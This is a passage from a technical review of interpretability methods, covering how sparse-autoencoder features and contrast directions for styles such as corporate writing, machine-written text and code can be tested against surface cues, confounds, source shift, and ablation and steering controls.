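Text can be authentic, in that a known person wrote it, and still read like the work of a marketing department. One user wrote headlines about child safety, such as "Summer Camp Safety: Essential Questions Parents Should Ask". The tokens in the old headlines that best matched the style vector were the colon, "ips" (from "Tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". The vector had captured a real habit of this user's, but many websites share it.

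Zhang and colleagues also had GPT rewrite this user's old headlines to end in exclamation marks. The style vector made from the rewritten headlines then produced a headline with an exclamation mark. This is a single example, but it suggests the method can pick up a consistent habit even when a model introduced it.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the other side of the contrast, looking for features of machine-written text in Gemma 2 2B. They summed each SAE feature over all the tokens in a text and trained a classifier on the totals, repeating this at every second layer. Layers 8 to 20 of the model's 26 worked well and generalised to new data, and layer 16 was best. Only 1–2% of the 16,000 or so features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. By reading the texts with the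 highest totals and by steering, the researchers interpreted five robust features at layer 16:

- 3608: excessive complexity
- 4645: assertive claims
- 6587: wordy introductions
- 8264: repetition
- 14161: formality

Most of these descriptions would also fit a company announcement, so it matters whether the features respond to machine authorship or to the style.

There is some evidence that these features respond to the style. Detection was hardest for essays and restaurant reviews, where models had imitated ordinary people. On texts from older models such as Flan and T0, the most general features did worse than chance. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that less formal, more personal prompts make machine text harder to detect. A good next test would be to run the same features on press releases written by people. Strong responses would suggest that chatbots' default style and corporate style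 share features.

The catalogue labels would have been little help in finding these features. They describe feature 3608 as concerning "tokens associated with mathematical expressions" and 4645 "keywords on diabetes". A feature can fire strongly on one narrow subject and weakly across many other texts, and summing over tokens lets the weak activations add up. The sum also depends on the length of the text. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that feature 8689, which detects text from GPT-3.5 and later models, is very sensitive to sentence length.

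The human and GPT-4o texts also differed in formatting. Human texts often had a space before commas, probably left over from preprocessing, and almost every GPT-4o text had double line breaks. The features most sensitive to these differences overlapped little with those the classifier relied on, which makes the style interpretation more credible but doesn't confirm it.

Translations of the same literary passage control for content better. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used novels in seven languages, with two published English translations of each paragraph and a third by a language model. The two human translations also differ from each other in register. In one line of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a Taoist begins "Such being the case" in one translation and says "Very good" in the other. A separate classifier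 told the three versions apart with 86% accuracy on average.

Scalena and colleagues gave the model 20 example translations, all by a human translator or all by a model, followed by a new paragraph to translate. They then used a linear probe on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the coming translation would read as human or machine. Accuracy peaked at about 95% in the middle layers, at layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

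Both kinds of prompt had the same number of examples, so the probe couldn't use that number to tell them apart. But the probe distinguished only human from machine style, because it treated the two translators as one category. The test also included only paragraphs where human examples had changed the style of the output, and these may have been easier to classify. A version for corporate style could use 20 announcements and 20 personal messages by the same employees, all about the same events. That would remove the difference between human and machine authorship.

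### The parts of a personal style

A person's style includes tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and point of view, and a model may not represent them all along one direction in its activations. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a language model rewrite an author's text with one aspect changed to its opposite, for example by making figurative language literal. For each aspect, they averaged the activations for four rewrites and subtracted that average from the activations for the original to get a direction.

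In Llama 3.2 3B, Tran and colleagues found that an author's directions for different aspects were all similar. After they removed the largest shared component, the remainders pointed partly against each other in 60% of pairs. The researchers interpret the shared component as information about authorship in general and the remainders as information about particular aspects.

The remainder averaged 0.63 of the full direction's length. A direction with a remainder of 0.63 has a shared part of about 0.78, because the two parts are perpendicular and $0.63^2 + 0.78^2 \approx 1$. The remainder was 0.36 for tone and 0.37 for vocabulary, but at least 0.82 for figurative language, perspective and structure.

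The way the researchers built the directions could explain part of this pattern. Every direction for an author starts from the same original text and subtracts model-written text, so all of them contain the difference between author and model. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component could partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. Arithmetic may also partly explain why the remainders oppose each other. If the shared component is close to the average of the directions, the remainders add up to nearly zero and must point away from each other on average.

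Steering gives better evidence that the remainders matter. Using the shared component alone gave an automatic style score of 0.267. Adding the combined remainders raised it to 0.339, while subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. Human raters mostly preferred the full method's rewrites to those of a specially trained system.

The multi-aspect method had a smaller advantage over a single direction when the target was just formal or informal writing. Corporate style is broader than formality, so a formality direction would probably capture only part of it.

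Evasiveness may be the hardest part of corporate style to isolate. GPT-4.1 judged that the intended aspect had changed more than any other in 98.5% of vocabulary rewrites and 93.5% of tone rewrites, but in only 63.5% of perspective rewrites and 25.5% of structure rewrites. A company can be evasive through perspective, by hiding who made a decision, or through structure, by not mentioning layoffs until the fourth paragraph. Model-written pairs for evasiveness are therefore likely to differ in other ways too.

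Some styles may have no feature of their own. Researchers compared features of Gemma-4B-IT when it answered as an assistant, played a role or wrote a story. They found features for several assistant traits, such as offering help, but none for the assistant's way of speaking. The near-absence of features for immersive, literary writing distinguished its speech.

One of these, feature 133 at layer 9, was active in 4.3% of assistant samples, but in 97.5–100% of samples for stories and for three of the four roles. It was active in 45% of samples for the fourth role, a teacher who spoke much like the assistant. Turning the feature down made the role-played characters sound like the assistant again.

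Corporate style might also consist partly of what it leaves out, such as "I", named people and vivid detail. If so, some of the best features for detecting it would activate more strongly on authentic text. A ranking that kept only features with higher activation on corporate text would miss them.

A style can also change how strongly features fire without changing which ones are active. In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell studied a model with a small set of extra weights trained on the writings of Marcus Aurelius. Most of the features specific to the new weights had no causal effect, though this depended partly on the layer. The style came mainly from changes in how strongly the original model's features fired, and these features were active together in clusters. Jaccard overlap would miss such changes because it records only whether a feature is active. Blackwell then applied the method to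 12 styles of advertising copy, which are closer to corporate writing than Marcus Aurelius's work is.

### Which layers?

Most of these studies found the clearest differences near the middle of the network, although they measured different things.

| Contrast | Model | Layers with the clearest result |
|---|---|---|
| User's own text against neutral model text | Llama 2 7B Chat, 32 layers | Probes improve with depth; steering works best from about 15 |
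| Human against machine-written text | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | 8 to 20, with 16 best |
| Human against machine translation style | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | 13 |
| Human against machine translation style | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | 21 |
| One author against another, by tone or perspective | Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | 10 to 20 |
| Features that change tone | Gemma-4B-IT, 34 layers | 17, out of 9, 17 and 22 |

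In Gemma-4B-IT, researchers counted the features that mainly changed the text's tone when steered, such as by making it formal, childlike or gritty. They found 5 at layer 9, 48 at layer 17 and 36 at layer 22. The nearly tenfold rise between layers 9 and 17 can't be explained by the number of candidate features, which rose less than threefold. The count was highest at layer 17, but three layers are too few to locate a peak precisely.

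The middle layers are therefore a reasonable first guess for where the model represents the tone of corporate writing. Jargon, like the brackets in code, should be detectable much earlier. Near the output, features may again be tied to particular words, as the one for "optimized" and "seamless" seems to be. For ordinary corporate text, the separation could then look about equally strong at every layer, even though different features produce it at different depths. Repeating the comparison on pairs without stock phrases would better show where the model represents tone.

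None of these models has more than about nine billion parameters, and no row in the table covers corporate text. Tran and colleagues come closest to comparing human styles, since their layer test compares two authors. The user-text, machine-text and translation results all involve a difference between human and model writing, so they may agree on the middle layers partly because that difference is easiest to detect there.

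### One feature, a cluster or a sum?

Corporate style could correspond to a single feature that responds to the style as a whole, or to a cluster of features, with some responding to product copy, some to legal notices and some to messages from management. It could also be just the sum of formality, jargon, positivity and evasiveness.

To test for a sum, a researcher can find a direction for each ingredient from its own contrast set, then try to rebuild the corporate direction from them:

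$$\mathbf{c}_\ell = \beta_F\mathbf{d}_F + \beta_J\mathbf{d}_J + \beta_P\mathbf{d}_P + \beta_E\mathbf{d}_E + \mathbf{r}_\ell$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_\ell$ is the difference in means between corporate and authentic texts at layer $\ell$. The four $\mathbf{d}$ vectors are the directions for formality, jargon, positivity and evasiveness, the $\beta$ values are their weights, and $\mathbf{r}_\ell$ is the remainder. The researcher then removes the four directions from the activations and trains a new probe on what is left. If the probe performs no better than chance on new texts, the sum is a good description of the difference. If the probe still beats chance, the texts also differ in something else, which could be corporate style itself, a feature missing from the sum or a confound such as topic.

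The three possibilities predict different results:

| Test on new texts | One feature | A cluster | A sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature compared with a probe on the full activations | About equal | Worse, but adding related features closes the gap | Worse, but adding features for the four ingredients closes the gap |
| Corporate and authentic texts matched on all four ingredients | The feature still separates them | The cluster still separates them | Nothing separates them |
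| Different kinds of corporate text | The feature fires on all of them | Different members fire on different kinds | The response follows the mix of ingredients |

The current evidence favours a cluster or a sum of features over a single feature. Kuznetsov and colleagues found several features for the style of machine-written text, and the directions in Tran and colleagues' study were only partly shared between aspects. In Gemma 3 270M, features for formality overlap little with those for other contrasts, which is weaker evidence for the same view. Zhang and colleagues' success with a single style vector doesn't count against this view, because a difference in means always produces one vector, however many features contribute.

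An SAE can also make a sum look like a single feature. Suppose that formality adds 2 along some direction and jargon adds 3. A feature that reads this direction with a bias of −4 fires only when both are present:

| Text | Value along the direction | SAE feature, $\max(0, \text{value} - 4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Formal only | 2 | 0 |
| Jargon only | 3 | 0 |
| Formal with jargon | 5 | 1 |

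The activations contain only a sum of formality and jargon, but the SAE's threshold makes the feature fire only when both are present. The feature therefore looks like a detector for corporate style, ignoring court judgments and casual messages full of jargon. The interaction defined earlier for the crossed design can reveal the threshold's effect, since it is $5 - 3 - 2 + 0 = 0$ along the direction and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for the SAE feature.

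The researcher should therefore measure the interaction in the residual stream as well as in the SAE features. A multilayer perceptron inside the model can apply a threshold similar to the SAE's and write the result to the residual stream, where later layers can use it. If the interaction is near zero in early layers and large along some direction in later ones, the model itself has combined the ingredients.

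## Does a selected feature track the category or a cue that comes with it?

A feature can top the ranking by detecting something that merely accompanies the category. Ma and colleagues tested how often this happens when researchers compare text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It responds reliably to reasoning and much less to other text.
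- It stays quiet on unrelated text that happens to contain phrases common in reasoning.
- It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

A high separation score is evidence only for the first.

### Trying to break "reasoning features"

The reasoning texts came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of questions on varied subjects with the reasoning written out. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each collection and cut them to 64 tokens. They ran the study in 22 configurations that differed in model, layer, reasoning collection or ranking measure. The 14 main configurations covered two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In each of these, they ranked SAE features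 by Cohen's $d$ and took the top 100. The average $d$ of those 100 features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 configurations.

They then tested every candidate by token injection:

1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the feature is most active in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into 500 unrelated texts, typically three tokens per text. There were eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or swapping them for random words.
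3. Compare the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's $d$.
4. Label the feature by the largest of the eight effects.

| Label | Effect of injection |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8, $p < 0.01$ |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, $p < 0.01$ |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, $p < 0.05$ |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or $p \ge 0.05$ |

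In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into the first three groups. The first group, the only one with a large effect, held 23% to 66%. In two older Gemma 2 models, at most six candidates per configuration were fully token-driven.

Luck explains little of the result, even though it is the best of eight attempts. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so a feature that did not respond to the inserted tokens would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time.

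The size of the effect is harder to judge because it depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate features' mean activation was 417 on unrelated text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning, so injection closed 94% of the gap between unrelated text and reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection closed only 36% of the gap. A few very active features evidently dominate the mean.

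Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, ran a second test on the candidates that survived injection. It read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and guessed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is a text that contains no reasoning but pushes the feature above half its highest activation on the reasoning texts. A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that keeps the feature below a tenth of that threshold. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and could stop once it had three of each.

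None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 tested in three other models. One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on passages such as a plan for explaining how software describes images, but it also fired on instructions for hikers crossing a mountain pass that used the same "to do this, first you need to" pattern. Another fired on a first-person solution to a problem about a girl giving away stickers, but not on an impersonal version of the same subtraction.

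Some of these counterexamples are debatable. Working out how to cross a mountain pass safely is arguably a kind of reasoning. Some paraphrases drop the reasoning steps. For example, one passage multiplies 63 by 400 in two stages, but one paraphrase includes only the point that patterns like powers of ten make large multiplications simpler. Gemini wrote the counterexamples and also gave the final verdict. Three successes in up to 50 attempts show that a feature can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. Running the same search on a feature with an uncontroversial meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would help show whether any feature can pass this test.

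The contrast was loose because worked mathematics differs from web text in subject as well as in reasoning, so the ranking was bound to pick up some features for mathematics. Better-matched sets might yield fewer features that track cues. But many researchers build their contrasts this loosely, and the injection result is a serious concern for their work.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature could still respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. The model could also spread information about reasoning over many features, or represent it in a way that no single direction captures.

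### Why an SAE may keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why this might happen. They write the activation on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v} + b\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and division into steps. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $n$ directions that are perpendicular to each other and to $\mathbf{v}$.

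The SAE in this model has one feature for each direction, so it could reproduce $\mathbf{h}$ exactly. But it minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activation. The best solution moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes zero.

The cue is a single coordinate of size $a$, so it keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part has a total size of about $b$, but divides it among $n$ coordinates of typical size $b/\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, more and more of these fall below the cut-off. The theorem says that the recovered share of the varied part, measured by squared length, is at most

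$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Suppose that $\lambda/b = 0.5$, which puts the cut-off at $0.25b$. With 16 dimensions, $u = 0.5 \times 4/2 = 1$, and the bound is $0.798 \times 0.607 \approx 48\%$. With 100 dimensions, $u = 2.5$, and the bound is $0.798 \times 0.0439/2.5 \approx 1.4\%$. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives much smaller shares:

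| Component | Typical size of each coordinate | Upper bound on share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, 16 dimensions | $0.25b$ | 48% | 15% |
| Varied, 100 dimensions | $0.10b$ | 1.4% | 0.24% |
| Cue with $a = b$ | $b$ | – | 56% |

The cue keeps three-quarters of its length, and therefore 56% of its squared length, however many dimensions the rest occupies.

Corporate style seems vulnerable to this effect. A notice can be guarded in its wording, perspective or structure, and the model may represent these forms of guardedness very differently, whereas "stakeholders" is the same word every time. An SAE could therefore learn a clear feature for "stakeholders" but fail to capture most of the guardedness.

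The stable part in the theorem need not be a word. If a model adds the same marker to every program, as in the equation for shared content plus a marker, that marker is also a single stable direction, and the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps `):`. Ma and colleagues offer the theorem only as motivation for their experiments, because it assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how SAEs learn in practice.

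Part of the problem may come from training on single tokens, since the chunk-level SAEs described earlier performed much better when the cue words were missing. Wang and colleagues also tested passages that had the cue words but no reasoning, and combined the two results into one score so that a feature couldn't score well by firing on everything.

### When the cue is part of the category

A sceptic could object that cues and categories are not really separate. Ma and colleagues agree that words are part of how people express reasoning. The objection is stronger for code. Python's grammar requires the colon after a function definition, so a feature that tracks syntax tracks part of what makes the text a program.

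But a mark that a category requires can also appear outside it. In prose, for example, `):` appears wherever a colon follows a bracketed remark. Its place in a program makes it syntax. A feature that tracks syntax should therefore fire on `):` at the end of a function definition but not in a letter. It should also fire on valid code that lacks these characters.

The working definition of corporate style has three parts: jargon, impersonality and guardedness. Removing the jargon from a notice makes it somewhat less corporate, so a feature that tracks corporate style should activate less. If the feature stops activating altogether, it was tracking the jargon.

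### A protocol for code and corporate style

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend varying lexical cues independently of the property under study. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy test for language models, explains that this can be done by building the combinations the original comparison left out, so that either the target or the confound can change while the other stays fixed. For code, the missing combinations are prose with the cue and code without it.

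Let $m$ be a feature's average activation on each kind of text. Two ratios then summarise the result:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{prose with cue}} - m_{\text{prose}}}{m_{\text{code}} - m_{\text{prose}}}, \qquad L = \frac{m_{\text{code}} - m_{\text{code without cue}}}{m_{\text{code}} - m_{\text{prose}}}$$

$R$ is the share of the normal gap that the cue produces by itself, and $L$ is the share that disappears when the cue is removed. For corporate style, company notices replace code and personal letters replace prose.

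| $R$ | $L$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The feature tracks the cue. |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The feature tracks something else, which could be the category or another cue. |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The feature needs the cue in its usual setting. |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The cue is one of several things that activate the feature. |

The tests below are proposals with invented examples, not reported results. For code, the researcher puts `):` and `def` into prose and collects programs with few symbols:

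| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Prose with `):` | We tried the café (the one by the river): it was closed. |
| Prose with "def" | That was def the best one. |
| Python with few symbols | `from math import pi` |
| SQL, a database language | `select name from staff order by name` |
| COBOL, an old business language | `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY` |

If a feature fires on the café sentence but not on the SQL query, it tracks punctuation. If it fires on the Python line but not on the other two programs, it is probably specific to Python. If it fires on all three programs and not on the prose, it is a good candidate for a feature that tracks code in general, though it might still respond to words such as "import" and "select". Shuffling the words of the SQL query keeps the vocabulary but breaks the grammar, so a feature that responds to those words should fire equally on both versions.

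Two problems can make the injection test misleading. Tokenizers often treat "def" at the start of a line and "def" after a space as different tokens, so the researcher should check that the inserted token is the one the feature responds to. Inserting any out-of-place token might also disturb the activations. Ma and colleagues compared injected texts with unaltered ones. Comparing them also with texts that have the same number of random tokens inserted would show whether the particular tokens matter.

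For corporate style, the researcher puts "stakeholders" and "leverage" into a personal letter, and removes the jargon from a company notice while leaving its evasions in place:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Original notice | As part of an ongoing realignment of resources, approximately 200 roles will be impacted. |
| Evasive notice without jargon | Some changes are being made to how work is shared out, and about 200 jobs will be affected. |
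| Frank notice with jargon | We are cutting 200 roles in our go-to-market teams. I overestimated demand. |
| Letter with jargon | Mum, I've told all the stakeholders (you, Dad and the dog) that I'm home on Friday. I plan to leverage your washing machine. |
| Letter with the ordinary sense of a word | I couldn't get enough leverage to open the jar. |

A feature that fires on the sentence about the jar tracks the word "leverage". If it fires on the sentence about the washing machine but not the one about the jar, it tracks the business sense of the word. A feature for guardedness should fire on both evasive notices but weakly, if at all, on the frank notice, both letters and the employee's message about the layoffs. If it fires strongly on that message, it may track layoffs instead.

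In the letter to Mum, the writer briefly imitates corporate style as a joke, so a short response to the two words isn't necessarily an error. The token-by-token activations are more informative than the total. A feature that tracks the style of the whole text should stay low through the rest of the letter and high throughout a corporate notice, even in passages without jargon.

The style tests are also worth repeating with a second SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two families of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on features that respond to single tokens. For 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but only 29% of function words, the two families closely agreed on the number of layers at which the feature was causally necessary. A guarded sentence may depend heavily on function words such as "some" and "by", so a result from one SAE is less reliable for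 corporate style than for code.

A language model can then search for counterexamples to the features that pass, as Gemini did. People who can't see the activations should check that a rewritten notice is still evasive and that a rewritten program still runs. The researcher should also measure how often each feature is wrong on a random sample of natural texts, because a successful search shows only that errors exist.

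A preliminary check for cues needs no texts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) takes the dot product of a feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every token, which is the vector the model looks up before its first layer. The tokens with the highest products are the most likely to switch the feature on. If the top tokens for a supposed code feature are `):`, `def` and `return`, those are the cues to test first. In Llama 3.1 8B, features with a coherent list of top tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. An incoherent list from a middle layer therefore doesn't rule out that the feature tracks a cue, because the residual stream there contains much more than the original embeddings.

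### Baselines that a claim must beat

A classifier given only the words, or only the punctuation, measures how well surface cues alone separate the two kinds of text. It will probably be almost perfect on ordinary Python and prose, so a feature can't do noticeably better there. The comparison becomes useful on the harder texts above, where the usual cues are missing or misleading. If a feature separates those texts and the classifier doesn't, the feature is much less likely to be tracking surface cues.

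A selected feature may still track a cue even when a word-based classifier scores poorly. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, performed near chance on the study's labels, but notes that this reduces the risk of a confound without removing it. Every coherent sentence in the study was also a control sentence, so coherence always coincided with the sentence's role in the experiment. TF-IDF also ignores word order, so it can miss a repeated sentence pattern like the one in the hiking instructions.

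Length needs its own baseline because it can differ between the categories. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained linear probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten the answers in several registers and tended to make the correct ones longer. A classifier given only the word count reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts, about the same range as the probes.

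Retraining probes on shuffled labels shows how well they score by chance. When Mishra and colleagues did this, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the best layer for a given model and register scored as high as 0.622. A researcher who reports the best layer should therefore compare it with the best layer from shuffled data. This comparison guards against chance results but doesn't rule out confounds.

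The last baseline is a model with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. It has learned nothing about programs or companies, yet its activations still depend on which tokens are in the text. Before the first layer, the average activation of a text is $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_t p_t\mathbf{e}_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of its tokens that are token $t$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is that token's random vector. A linear probe then computes

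$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_t p_t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_t)$$

which is a weighted count of tokens. It should separate most Python from most prose without any training of the model. Only the margin by which the trained model does better is evidence of something learned. To compare SAE features, the researcher has to train a new SAE on the random model, since the original dictionary won't fit its activations.

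### Testing on new sources

Texts from the same source share patterns that no list of cues will cover. A feature selected for corporate style using one company's press releases might respond to that company's standard closing paragraph. New texts from the same company would contain the paragraph too, so the test needs texts from other companies.

The medical probes show how much performance can depend on the source. Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from a US medical licensing exam, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had Claude write every pair in four registers. For each of four models, they trained probes on the textbook register, then tested them on 100 new questions in all four registers.

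| Register of the test texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 |
| Patient's question | 0.728 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 |

The average drop outside the textbook register was 0.095 when the best layer for each register was chosen on the test questions themselves. It was 0.160 with one layer per model, chosen on textbook questions alone. With the layer chosen this second way, the drop was 0.21 on questions from one other exam collection and 0.12 on questions from a second. Changing the source therefore caused a larger drop than changing the register in one case and a smaller drop in the other.

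The greater length of the correct answers doesn't explain all of this performance. On 84 questions from a medical forum, with correct and incorrect claims that differed by only a word or two, word count was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, but the probes for the two largest models reached 0.68 and 0.70. The probes for the two smaller models reached only 0.54 and 0.61.

In this study, register is a disturbance that a good correctness probe should ignore. A corporate-style feature should instead track the manner of writing and ignore the subject, the company and the type of document. The study therefore provides no evidence about how well a style feature would transfer, but it does show that a direction can work on new texts from its own source and lose much of its accuracy on texts from another.

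Feature rankings also depend on the source of the text. When Ma and colleagues selected reasoning features separately from their two collections, the top-100 lists for the same model and layer shared only 11 to 32 features. A researcher could select corporate features separately from press releases and internal memos, then keep those on both lists. This would remove most cues found in only one kind of document, but a feature for a word common to both, such as "stakeholders", would remain and still need the injection test.

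An activation threshold set on one kind of text may not work on another, even when the feature still ranks the two categories in the right order. In Llama 3 8B, the probe score that best divided correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 for textbook language and 0.04 for colloquial language. If a corporate feature seems to disappear on memos, the researcher should compare its activations on memos with those on personal messages before concluding that it has failed. It may still be more active on nearly every memo than on the messages, but below the threshold that worked for press releases.

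## Does the model use the feature that the contrast found?

Even if a feature has passed the tests for cues, the model's output may not depend on it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the feature while the model is running and compare the output with what the model writes without the change.

### Ablation and steering

Ablating SAE feature $i$ subtracts its activation times its decoder direction:

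$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Some researchers instead set $f_i$ to zero and pass the SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer. That also discards everything the SAE failed to capture, so the output can change even where feature $i$ was inactive. Running the model on the unedited reconstruction shows how much of the change comes from this loss.

A difference-in-means direction has no activation of its own, so the researcher works with the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along it. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $m_P$ is the average component for prose, then

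$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x} - m_P)\,\mathbf{u}$$

moves a code text to where prose usually lies. Setting the component to zero is riskier. If code averages 8 and prose 2, zero is typical of neither.

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the output away from the property. Studies scale $\alpha$ differently, so a strength of 5 in one is not comparable with a strength of 5 in another. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a multiple of the activation of the most active feature at that point. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses the steered feature's mean activation on examples that the model got right.

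### Controls

Any large enough change to the activations will alter the output, so the researcher should compare the effect of adding the feature's direction with that of adding a random direction of the same length. For ablation, removing a random feature is too weak a control, because most features are inactive on any given token and removing them changes nothing. It is fairer to remove an equally active feature, or to subtract a random vector of the same length as the one the ablation removed.

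Testing the model on other text shows whether the change is specific. Ablating a code feature should make the model worse at predicting code and leave its predictions of prose almost unchanged. An average score can hide damage. When Cho and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, but 264 answers changed from right to wrong while 299 changed from wrong to right.

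Fluency needs a separate check because broken text can score well. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with a feature for hair. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. The repetitive text would rank first on a count of the word, so they chose the strength with the highest ratio of concept words to perplexity. Perplexity rises as text becomes less natural.

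With these controls in place, the possible results have different meanings for the two cases:

| Result | Code feature | Corporate-style feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation has a specific effect | The model relies on the feature when it continues a program. | The model relies on the feature to keep an announcement impersonal or guarded, provided that readers notice the change and the facts stay the same. |
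| Ablation has no effect | Features for `def` or `):` may supply the same information. | Other ingredients of the style may be enough, or the test may have asked for a word that style doesn't affect. |
| Steering has a specific effect | The direction can make the model write code after an English prompt, though the model may not normally use it that way. | The direction can make a text more corporate. If only jargon increases, it is a direction for jargon. |
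| Steering has no effect | The feature may detect code without promoting it, or the strength may be wrong. | The same explanations apply, and one feature may be too small a part of the style. |

### How far a model must move before it responds

One group of researchers compared contrast directions with SAE features by measuring how strongly the rest of the network responds to each. They reasoned that a model with more features than dimensions must be robust to the slight overlaps between those features, so a small push in an arbitrary direction should have little effect on later layers. A push along a direction that the model computes with should affect them at a much smaller size than a push in an arbitrary direction would.

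They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, and built difference-in-means directions for three contrasts: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Each side of a contrast had 30 prompts, matched in meaning with those on the other side. For example, the English prompt "The sun rises in the" was paired with its Mandarin equivalent.

The researchers then took ten new prompts from one side and rotated the activation vector of the last token towards the other side, keeping its length constant. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the part of the direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$, scaled to length 1, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ gives

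$$\mathbf{x}'(\theta) = \cos\theta\;\mathbf{x} + \sin\theta\;\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\mathbf{v}$$

At 20 degrees, the vector has moved by about 35% of its length. The researchers made this change at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs. They measured the response as the distance between the changed and unchanged activations at the second-to-last layer.

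For comparison, they rotated each vector towards ten of the SAE features most active on the prompt, one at a time. They also tried random features from the dictionary and features active on the opposite side, and got similar results. Their random directions were differences between the activations of random web texts. These directions are a stronger baseline than purely random vectors because real activations vary a lot along them.

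In every reported combination, the contrast direction produced a response at a much smaller angle than the SAE features or the random directions did. SAE features mostly behaved like random directions. The Python–Haskell results are for Gemma only, and the Llama and Qwen results are for English and Mandarin.

The English–Mandarin result in Gemma held when they added the direction without fixing the vector's length, when they measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities, and when they intervened at layer 8, though the initial flat stretch was less pronounced there. In Qwen, a rotation of about 20 degrees also changed what the model wrote, with Mandarin peaking at about 80% of output tokens.

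The researchers call these results preliminary. They didn't compare code with prose, since Python and Haskell are both code. The programming or natural language a text is written in also immediately affects which token can come next. Corporate style usually leaves many next words possible, so a direction for it might produce a weaker response even if the model uses that direction.

### Is this evidence against SAE features?

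The researchers interpret the weak response to SAE features as evidence that SAEs don't find the features a model really computes with. Another possibility is that a category such as "Mandarin" is a sum of many features, each of which has little effect alone. The difference in means contains all of them at once:

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{M} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{E} = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,M} - \bar f_i^{\,E}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

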